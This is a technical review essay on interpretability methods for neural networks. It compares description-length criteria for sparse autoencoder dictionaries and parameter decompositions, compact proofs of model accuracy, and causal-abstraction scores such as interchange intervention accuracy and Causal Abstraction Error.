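Suppose A and B are each on 10 per cent of the time. If each feature is coded separately, a feature that is on with probability $p$ takes $H(p)$ bits, where $H$ is the entropy, so the two-feature dictionary takes $2 \times 0.469 = 0.938$ bits. If A and B are independent, they coincide 1 per cent of the time, and the three-feature dictionary takes $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954$ bits. The smaller dictionary is then better, even though its L0 is higher. If they coincide 9 per cent of the time, the three-feature dictionary takes only $2H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598$ bits and is better. The two dictionaries are equally good when A and B coincide about 2.5 per cent of the time, which is only two and a half times as often as chance.

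Their other example involves concepts at different levels of generality. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs are about animals, and half of those are about birds. A standard SAE might learn one feature for birds and one for all other animals, which takes $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits. A hierarchical code encodes whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird, which takes $H(0.2) + 0.2 \times H(0.5) = 0.922$ bits. Its L0 is higher, at 0.3 rather than 0.2, because a bird switches on two features. Anyone judging by L0 would therefore reject the dictionary with the broad "animal" feature, even though it takes fewer bits.

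The table extends these examples with the description length for coding all the features jointly, and with a dictionary that has ordinary, separately coded features for "animal" and "bird".

| Situation | Features | L0 | Bits under the code described | Bits if coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| A and B independent | A alone; B alone; both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
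| A and B coincide 9% of the time | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.595 |
| A and B coincide 9% of the time | A alone; B alone; both | 0.11 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| Animals and birds | Other animal; bird | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.922 |
| Animals and birds | Animal; bird only if animal | 0.30 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Animals and birds | Animal; bird | 0.30 | 1.191 | 0.922 |

With joint coding, the alternative dictionaries in each situation give descriptions of exactly the same length, because they are different ways of labeling the same set of possibilities. For example, "A and B are both on" and "the combined feature is on" convey the same information. So compression alone gives no reason to prefer one dictionary to another here. The preference comes entirely from the rule that features must have separate codes, which makes descriptions longer the more information a dictionary's features carry about each other.

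Ayonrinde and colleagues call the rule independent additivity. They defend it by arguing that people can understand a large dictionary only if they can interpret its features one at a time, since nobody can keep track of every interaction among thousands of features. They allow hierarchies because a person can still understand each small tree of features by itself. This position is sensible, but it is a claim about human readers, and much of the argument that seems to depend on compression depends on this claim instead.

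The last two rows use the same inputs, but the feature that gives the shortest description changes with the coding rule. If "animal" and "bird" must have fully separate codes, keeping the broad "animal" feature takes 1.191 bits, and replacing it with the narrower "other animal" takes far fewer. If the code for "bird" may depend on "animal", keeping the broad feature takes the fewest bits.

### Charging for the dictionary

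Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do include the cost of the dictionary. They study features that consist of a block of several directions. A block switches on or off as a unit, and when it is on, the position of the activation within the block can carry further detail. For an activation $x$ and an allowed distortion $\delta$, the description has four parts:

$$L_\delta(x) = \underbrace{\log_2 \binom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(z)}_{\text{positions within them}} + \underbrace{L_\delta(r)}_{\text{what they miss}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N} L(D)}_{\text{dictionary}}$$

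Here $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, and the bits needed to describe the dictionary $D$ are spread over the $N$ tokens in the dataset. Blocks save bits mainly on the first term. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary SAE would need about 247 bits to identify the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288. Larger blocks also leave less unexplained, but they require more numbers to specify the position within each block.

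Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on the activations of DINOv3, a model that processes images. They couldn't choose a block size from reconstruction accuracy alone, because accuracy kept improving as they added blocks, let more of them be active or made them larger. They therefore compared description lengths, in bits, at a fixed distortion. They chose this distortion by degrading DINOv3's activations and checking how well the model's features still supported other tasks. Image classification hardly suffered until the activations had lost 20 per cent of their variance, while depth estimation stayed close to its original accuracy only if they lost no more than 10 per cent. This is a principled way to define "adequate", though the definition depends on the task.

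At 20 per cent distortion, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions in one of the three designs that Fel and colleagues tested. The best size was one to three dimensions in another design and larger in the third. They consider the general advantage of blocks more reliable than any particular block size, because description lengths differed little near the optimum. Blocks also used only about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

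Counting bits favours fewer and broader units for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image model. Each of these neurons responds to curves in a limited range of orientations, and an SAE divides the orientations among many features in much the same way. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers every orientation, with the position inside the block indicating which one. They conclude that the large number of separate curve features comes from the SAE and not from the network. The block keeps the detail about orientation, but represents it as a coordinate within one feature instead of as a list of separate features.

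*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes dictionary size in a simpler way. It adds a penalty for each dictionary entry that is used at all, along with the usual penalties for reconstruction error and active features.

### Components and the wiring between them

A feature dictionary leaves out how its parts interact. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, extend description length to cover the interactions as well. They picture an explanation as a wiring diagram of boxes, where each box computes some function, and give it a total cost of

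$$L = \underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{representation cost}} + \underbrace{L(\text{interpretation})}_{\text{interpretation cost}}$$

The representation cost covers the diagram and the function $f$ in each box. The interpretation cost covers expressing those functions in terms that a person understands. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is at least as large as the length of the shortest explanation, so it can stand in for that length, which nobody can measure directly. As in the SAE case, they want the explanation with the lowest total cost among those that meet a fidelity threshold set by the user.

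Now suppose a researcher redraws the diagram without changing what the network computes. The parsimony criterion says that the new diagram is better if and only if

$$\text{decrease in representation cost} \;\ge\; \text{increase in interpretation cost}$$

Replacing a few tangled components with a compact but unfamiliar formula may save many bits of representation and still make the explanation worse. Dividing a complicated component into simple ones involves a similar trade-off, because the components take fewer bits to describe but the wiring between them takes more. The best level of detail is the point at which further division would add more bits for wiring than it would save on components.

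In an appendix, Gauderis and colleagues work through a small linear classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 bits for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, both using a shared intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
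| Colour output reads only its own inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

They say that the direction of the inequalities matters more than the exact number of bits assigned to each component. This is right for the last two rows. The final diagram has fewer parameters and less wiring, so it is shorter however many bits each takes. The comparison with the single matrix is less secure. The final diagram has 56 fewer parameters, which saves 448 bits, but it has six more boxes and wires. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits, the single matrix would be shorter.

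The final diagram isn't the shortest either. On the animal side, the inputs pass through two successive matrices. Because the classifier is linear, we can multiply these into a single matrix, which has 64 parameters instead of 136. Counting bits as we did originally, the total falls to 1,136. The new diagram computes the same function but leaves out an intermediate step that the classifier performs. Someone who wants to know how the classifier works might reasonably prefer the longer description, so it matters whether the fidelity threshold applies only to the output or also to the internal steps.

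### Dividing up the parameters

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use description length to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. They divide the network's parameters instead of its activations, looking for components that add up to the original parameters. On any given input, as few components as possible should be necessary, and each should be as simple as possible. They measure simplicity by rank, which for a matrix is roughly the number of independent directions it acts on. The ideal cost of describing what the network uses on an input is

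$$L(x) = \sum_{\text{active } c} \left( \log_2 C + \alpha \cdot \text{rank}(c) \right)$$

where $C$ is the number of components and $\alpha$ is the number of bits of precision for each rank-one part. Naming an active component costs $\log_2 C$ bits, and describing its activity costs $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank.

Take two rank-one parts that are often active together. As separate components, they cost $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits on an input that uses both. As one component of rank two, they cost $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$, because there is only one name to send. But the merged component also costs an extra $\alpha$ bits whenever the input needs only one of the parts. Merging therefore pays if

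$$\frac{\text{how often both are active}}{\text{how often only one is active}} > \frac{\alpha}{\log_2 C}$$

With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 10$, the parts should merge if they are active together more often than apart. With $\alpha = 40$, they should merge only if they are active together more than four times as often as apart. At $\alpha = 0$ everything merges into a single component, the original network, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit every component shrinks to rank one. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as controlling the resolution of the decomposition, which makes it the clearest case in this literature of a coding choice that directly sets the level of detail.

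They tested an approximate version of the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. In one of the networks, the mechanisms were spread across several layers, so dividing the network into layers or neurons would not have found them. In a fourth network, which they built by hand, the components mostly matched the four functions the network computed, but small changes in the method's settings led to very different results. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that is less sensitive to its settings and works on slightly larger models.

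Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method breaks each matrix into rank-one pieces, then tests which pieces an input needs by searching for ablations of the supposedly unnecessary ones that would disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than in methods that decompose activations. Many of the pieces in attention layers spanned several heads, so the usual practice of treating each head as the natural unit would have split them.

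They also provide a procedure, based on description length, for merging the rank-one pieces into larger components. However, they rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the pieces as they were. This is a good sign for the method, but most of their analysis is therefore at the finest setting and provides little evidence about whether merging by description length would produce sensible larger components.

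### Short proofs

Length can also measure the work needed to check a claim about a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They proved lower bounds on how often each transformer is right, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

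The most direct proof treats the transformer as a black box and runs it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ operations. Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the transformer works. Its single attention head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses the transformer's division into separate paths to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It assumes the worst-case order and takes about $2^{25}$ operations. A family of even shorter proofs uses the full explanation of the mechanism to treat many small numbers as a group.

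| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof's calculation is about four million times shorter than the first's, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof's calculation is only 16 times shorter than the second's, and its bound is another 25 points lower. The best proof therefore depends on the guarantee needed. The second is the best choice for a guarantee of 90 per cent, and the third is enough for 70 per cent.

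This approach has an advantage over counting the bits in a dictionary, because a false explanation can be very concise but won't yield a short proof with a good bound. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for transformers that fitted the simplified account more closely. Understanding the model also helped directly. For the shortest type of proof, knowing which of two terms barely varies led to a better way of combining them, which raised the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent at roughly the same length.

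The method can also penalise a good explanation, because a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of everything the explanation omits. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices at once, the actual error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was so large that the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, a coarse explanation of a large network could be accurate on nearly every input and still not yield a useful bound. Adding detail would then improve the score, but mostly by describing noise. All of this evidence comes from tiny transformers without MLP layers, and nobody has yet shown that the method gives useful bounds for large models.

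### Three measures of simplicity

L0, bits and arithmetic operations are all ways of measuring simplicity, and they needn't agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures that people often run together:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits.
- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

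The hundreds of "this token comes next" features from the first section show how these measures can differ. Listed separately, the features score badly on parsimony because there are so many. They may still be fairly concise to transmit if only one is active at a time. Their Kolmogorov complexity could also be low, since a short program might generate the whole list from one rule about repetition and a table of tokens that the model already contains.

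L0 is a kind of parsimony, because it counts active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a simple count gives a very complicated entity the same weight as a trivial one. This is a serious weakness when comparing levels of detail, because one attention block and one neuron would each count as one. Conciseness avoids this by giving more weight to a complicated part, but measuring it requires a code for writing the description. Kolmogorov complexity comes closest to the idea that a single rule can unify many cases, but no algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers can only set an upper bound using the shortest program they have found.

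Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that replacing sparsity with description length solved three problems for SAEs: undesirable feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique best dictionary. This claim seems too strong. The example of A and B shows that minimizing description length leads to splitting once two features coincide often enough, and the choice of dictionary size depends on an error tolerance that someone has to choose. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the right measure of simplicity an open question, which fits the evidence better.

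### Who chooses the code?

The main objection to this view is that a description's length in bits depends on the code, which somebody has to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues raise it in a section heading: "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?" In the cases above, the preferred level of detail changed with the number of bits assigned to wiring, the precision $\alpha$, whether one feature's code could depend on another's, and whether the dictionary counted toward the total length. If a researcher can get a coarser or finer answer by adjusting these choices, the shortest description partly reflects the researcher's preferences.

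One standard reply appeals to Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the program describes. This amount hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between two candidate explanations of one behaviour, which is sometimes only a few per cent.

Gauderis and colleagues accept that the code is a choice and suggest making it deliberately. They propose a comonotonic code, which ranks diagrams by description length in the same order as people would rank them by ease of interpretation. If researchers expect sparse or hierarchical diagrams to be easier to understand, the code should give those diagrams shorter descriptions. Under a comonotonic code, any change that lowers the representation cost can't raise the interpretation cost, so it always satisfies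 the parsimony criterion.

The result is correct, but to build such a code, researchers would already have to know which of two diagrams is easier to interpret, and then they could compare the diagrams directly. The proposal is more useful if people can judge simple cases reliably and want a program to apply those judgements to millions of cases they will never look at. Researchers would then need to test with human readers whether the code ranks the unfamiliar cases correctly, and Gauderis and colleagues report no such test.

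They also appeal to the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture from earlier work by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It holds, roughly, that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. On this view, a network performs well because it has learned regularities in the world, people use many of the same regularities to think about the world, and compression tends to reveal them. If so, a reasonable code should lead to understandable parts even without a precise model of human readers. The pen strokes in MNIST are consistent with this view, as are the mechanisms that Braun and colleagues recovered, although they had built or chosen those networks to have simple mechanisms.

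Gauderis and colleagues stress that their theorems don't depend on this optimism. If a network has no simple interpretation, they say, the search for a shorter description under a comonotonic code will fail, and the failure will be informative. In practice, the failure would be hard to interpret, because a search can also fail if the code was wrong or if the algorithm missed a shorter description that exists, as the 1,136-bit version of their own classifier shows.

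The objection doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Some explanations are shorter than their rivals under any reasonable weighting, as when one diagram has both fewer parameters and less wiring. Others are shorter only within a certain range of weightings, which researchers can calculate and report. Someone who claims that 20 components best describe a network could show how far $\alpha$ or the length assigned to each wire can change before the answer becomes 10 or 200. If the answer changes with every small adjustment, it depends more on the choice of code than on the network.

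## The view that causal structure sets the level

The length of a description depends on the chosen code. Causal abstraction tests explanations by experiment instead of counting bits. It treats an explanation as a small causal model, with variables and rules for how they affect each other. Researchers check whether a change to this model has the same consequences as the corresponding change to the network. If it always does, a coarse explanation can be exactly true rather than an approximation of a finer one. On this view, the right level is one at which the network's causal structure divides into the variables that the explanation names.

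### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Take a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its hidden neurons compute

$$a = x + 2y, \qquad b = y, \qquad c = z$$

and its output is $o = a - b + c$. Someone proposes that the network follows a two-step algorithm, which first adds $X$ and $Y$ to get an intermediate sum $S$, then adds $Z$ to get the output $O$. No single neuron holds $x + y$, so it isn't obvious whether the proposal is true. *Causal Abstraction* gives a definition that settles the matter in four steps.

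1. Partition the network's variables. Here $a$ and $b$ together correspond to $S$, the inputs and output correspond to themselves, and $c$ corresponds to nothing.
2. Choose a value map for each group, which translates the state of the group into a value of the high-level variable. For $S$ the map is $a - b$.
3. Match the interventions. Fixing $a = 9$ and $b = 2$ in the network corresponds to fixing $S = 7$ in the algorithm, and so does fixing $a = 12$ and $b = 5$. Fixing $a$ alone has no counterpart, because $a$ alone doesn't determine $S$.
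4. Compare the results. If $z = 3$, the network outputs 10 under either intervention, and the algorithm outputs $7 + 3 = 10$.

One can draw the comparison as a diagram with the algorithm on top and the network below:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} S = 7 & \longrightarrow & O = 10 \\ \uparrow & & \uparrow \\ a = 9,\; b = 2 & \longrightarrow & o = 10 \end{array}$$

There are two routes from the bottom left to the top right. We can translate first and then run the algorithm, or run the network first and then translate. The diagram commutes if both routes give the same answer. In general, the requirement is

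$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

where $L_i$ is the state of the network under an intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates that state into high-level values, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the algorithm under the matching intervention. If this holds for every intervention that has a counterpart, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

A rival algorithm might add $Y$ and $Z$ first. It gives the right total for every input, so input-output tests can't distinguish it from the original proposal. But suppose $b$ and $c$ stand for its intermediate sum, with $b + c$ as the value map. On the input $x = 1$, $y = 2$, fixing $b = 5$ and $c = 4$ sets the intermediate sum to 9, so the rival algorithm outputs 10. The network outputs $5 - 5 + 4 = 4$, so the diagram doesn't commute and the rival fails under this alignment.

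Several levels can satisfy the definition of causal abstraction at once. The network is an abstraction of itself, and an algorithm that computes the total directly from the three inputs is also an abstraction of the network. Causal abstraction can therefore show that an intermediate sum is a legitimate part of an explanation, but not that an explanation should include it.

### Interchange interventions

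In a real network, nobody can try every value of every group of neurons, and most values would never occur on a real input. Researchers therefore use values that the network produces on other inputs. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the source, record some of its activations, and insert them while the network processes a second input, the base. They do the same to the algorithm and compare the outputs. With a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6), the adding algorithm takes $S = 9$ from the source and $Z = 3$ from the base, and outputs 12. The network takes $a = 14$ and $b = 5$ from the source and also outputs 12.

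Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is one of a family of graded scores in *Causal Abstraction*. To define such a score, a researcher chooses how to compare the two models' states, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the results. IIA compares only the outputs and averages the results. Someone worried about a rare refusal mechanism could instead give more weight to dangerous inputs, or report the worst disagreement. *Causal Abstraction* lets these choices depend on the situation, because safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs but not for others.

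The partition is also a practical problem. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). If the first neuron stood for the first input, replacing its value with its value from the source should change the answer to true. But the output after the swap is about −0.26, and the network answers "true" only for positive outputs, so the answer stays false. Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees makes every swap work, because the network implements the algorithm in directions that don't line up with the neurons.

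Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting an orthogonal matrix with gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. At each step it rotates the activations, swaps a few of the rotated dimensions between inputs, rotates back, and measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both equal or both unequal), the method found variables for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an IIA of 100 per cent.

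IIA also reached 100 per cent in a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The high-level variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues could break this variable into a representation of each word, so the network seemed to be storing the two words rather than the relation between them. They couldn't do the same with the relations in the equality network. A perfect IIA therefore didn't show whether the relation or the words were the better level, and they had to test the finer hypothesis separately to find out.

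### The trivial model scores perfectly

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found a more direct way that IIA can favour a coarse explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested seven hypotheses about each layer. Under three of these, the layer stores one of the numbers separately, and under another three, it has already added a particular pair. The last has a single variable equal to the complete sum and specifies no intermediate steps.

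This last hypothesis scored 100 per cent at every layer because swapping everything that matters to the answer always swaps the answer. A causal model whose inputs connect directly to its output cannot fail this test for the same reason. Each intermediate variable adds another way to be wrong, so a researcher who simply maximised IIA would end up with an explanation that had no intermediate variables.

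The other hypotheses were more informative but less accurate. The hypothesis of three separate numbers fitted well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the hypothesis of the complete sum did. Between those layers the network changed gradually, and no nontrivial hypothesis fitted perfectly. Of the three pairs, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second.

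Pîslar and colleagues responded by letting different hypotheses cover different inputs. A combined model might claim that the layer has added the first two numbers on some inputs, still stores the third separately on others, and follows no stated intermediate step on the rest. They define its strength as the proportion of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial hypothesis:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

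A greedy algorithm builds the combined model. Given a minimum IIA, it finds the largest set of inputs on which some hypothesis meets that minimum, removes those inputs, and repeats until no hypothesis can cover any more. At layer 7 of the adding network, combinations covered more inputs than single hypotheses when the required IIA was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

They repeated the experiment with Boolean expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which have 64 possible inputs, and analysed layer 10. When they required an IIA of 100 per cent, single hypotheses covered at most half the inputs, while one combination of hypotheses covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

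Reporting strength next to IIA is a clear improvement, since the trivial model now gets a strength of zero. But strength measures how many inputs an explanation covers, not how much it explains about each. "The layer stores the first number" and "the layer has added the first two" count equally. Combining hypotheses also makes the explanation longer, because it has to list which inputs belong to which hypothesis. The algorithm groups inputs because swaps between them succeed, and the groups needn't correspond to any rule the network follows. A short rule for the groups, such as "small numbers", would be better evidence that the network has two ways of adding.

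### What an unrestricted map can do

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example of what can happen with other maps. A circuit takes two pairs of bits. One internal variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches. Another, $D_2$, directly computes the final answer, which is whether both pairs match or neither does. No variable records whether the second pair matches.

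One can still work out whether the second pair matches from the other two variables. If the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. So a reversible recoding that replaces $D_2$ with "$D_1$ equals $D_2$" turns the circuit into one that appears to check each pair and then compare the results. Intervening on the new variable means rewiring $D_2$ and not just setting its value, but the two descriptions imply the same result for every intervention. Yet it seems odd to say that the original circuit checks the second pair.

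Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a general problem. An alignment map, in their sense, is any reversible function that recodes a layer's activations before researchers assign parts of the result to the algorithm's variables. If there is no limit on how complicated this function can be, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

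- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the first two assumptions. If a layer's activations always identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can act as an enormous lookup table that gives the value each of the algorithm's variables should have on that input. The third assumption guarantees that the network can produce whatever output the algorithm requires after a swap. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic. They prove that, ignoring rounding errors, randomly initialised transformers almost certainly satisfy the second.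 They concede that the third may fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. To test whether it can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network. They began with a three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs. Under linear maps, the IIA for "check both pairs" dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the information is no longer there in usable form. Under the non-linear map, the drop disappeared. The same kind of map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in untrained networks with random weights.

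They then tested the indirect-object task on the Pythia family of language models. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights. The 410-million-parameter model starts to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including step zero. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

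Non-linear maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for comparing pairs has to store the whole first object, and its IIA stayed near 50 per cent under every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their reversible network was too small for this, since the activations seem to contain the information.

### Limits on the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as it should if IIA measures something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that linear maps are the right kind, but say they can't justify this formally. They also found cases where a linear map's IIA was higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

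Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers know of exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its magnitude gives the position. They add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. *Causal Abstraction* leaves linearity out of the theory and treats each way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis to test. The theorem makes that position harder to hold, because the hypothesis will always pass the test if the map is powerful enough.

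Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps worked on held-out sentences, but IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for word order. This simple check would have exposed the misleading results for the indirect-object task.

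Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, however strange, because the map gives a researcher full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If we explain this by saying that she checks each pair and then compares the results, we expect her to cope with a pair of arrows too. A lookup table for shapes and faces would give us no reason to expect that. An algorithm helps to predict new behaviour only if the network stores the algorithm's variables in a form that the network can apply to new cases.

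This seems the best of the replies, though they overstate one part of it. They write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn, which is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. Judging explanations by how well they generalise also makes the choice of level depend on which new cases one tries, since an explanation in terms of individual words might predict some of them better than one in terms of relations.

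### Ten systems with known explanations

These scores are easier to judge on systems whose correct explanation is known in advance. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems for which experts agree on a high-level explanation. They include a gas of simulated particles that follows the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a network of genes, a transformer compiled from a known program, and the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. For each system, they specified the detailed model, the explanation and the map between them, then damaged one of the three to make an invalid version. A good score should distinguish the valid version from the invalid one.

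They tested more than thirty scores from four families:

- Observational scores ask whether the explanation reproduces the system's outputs. Some also penalise complexity, as description length does.
- Functional scores ask whether the outputs respond to changes in the inputs in the same way.
- Information-theoretic scores ask whether the system's internal states contain the explanation's variables.
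- Causal scores ask whether interventions have matching effects.

Only causal scores reliably separated valid from invalid explanations. Observational scores often can't distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. Several functional and information-theoretic scores instead gave high errors even to correct explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also introduce a score of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It averages the mismatch between what the explanation predicts and what the system does:

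$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(H_{\nu},\; \tau(L_{\mu})\big)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the explanation, $\mu$ is a matching intervention on the system, and $D$ measures the difference between the results. CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it often intervenes on several variables at once. It also disturbs the unmapped variables, which the explanation leaves out as irrelevant. If disturbing them changes the result, they are relevant, and the error goes up.

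Six small experiments show what each of these additions contributes. In each, the invalid explanation has a fault that is invisible in ordinary use.

| Fault in the explanation | IIA | CAE without unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that affects the outcome | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Omits a backup path through two variables | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Gives the wrong value for an intermediate step | Missed | Found | Found |
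| Includes an intermediate step that has no effect | Found | Found | Found |
| Gives the wrong rule for a state that no input produces | Found | Found | Found |
| Treats a working intermediate step as a side effect | Missed | Found | Found |

The backup path resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The output normally copies an intermediate variable, but it also switches on if exactly one of two omitted variables is on. Those two variables never switch on in ordinary use, so only a test that disturbs them can reveal the path.

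The comparison with IIA is less convincing. In the third row, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $m + 3$, while the faulty explanation has $m = 3x$ followed by $\tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Fixing $m = 6$ gives 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation, which is how CAE detects the fault. But the two differ only in the units of $m$, and a value map that multiplied by 1.5 would make the explanation correct. Because IIA lets the inputs determine the value map, accepting the explanation is arguably correct. The last two rows are stranger because they show the reverse of what IIA's definition implies. Swapping activations between real inputs can never produce a state that no input produces, and it should easily reveal that an intermediate step affects the output. IIA's poor result may therefore be partly due to how Méloux and colleagues implemented it.

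The benchmark has other limits. Only the logic circuit and the gene network have unmapped variables, so in the other eight systems the test for omitted parts has nothing to disturb. The only neural network is the compiled transformer, which is much tidier than a trained one. About 30 interventions were enough to detect most faults, but rarer faults require more. If an explanation fails on one input in a thousand, it would take around 3,000 random interventions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

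### Two valid levels

The benchmark includes two valid explanations of the same processor. One describes it in terms of logic gates, the other in terms of the instructions a programmer would use, and both are abstractions of the same transistors. CAE should be near zero for each, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

This follows from the mathematics. Méloux and colleagues prove that if $A$ is the most detailed model, $B$ a coarser one and $C$ coarser still, then under certain conditions on how one samples the interventions,

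$$\text{CAE}(A, C) \le \text{CAE}(A, B) + \text{CAE}(B, C)$$

If both steps are exact, the right-hand side is zero, so the coarsest explanation is also exact. They accept that CAE evaluates a given explanation and map, and that whether a valid explanation is at an appropriate level is a separate question. They also accept that CAE doesn't rule out the contrived maps of Sutter and colleagues, although it makes them harder to construct.

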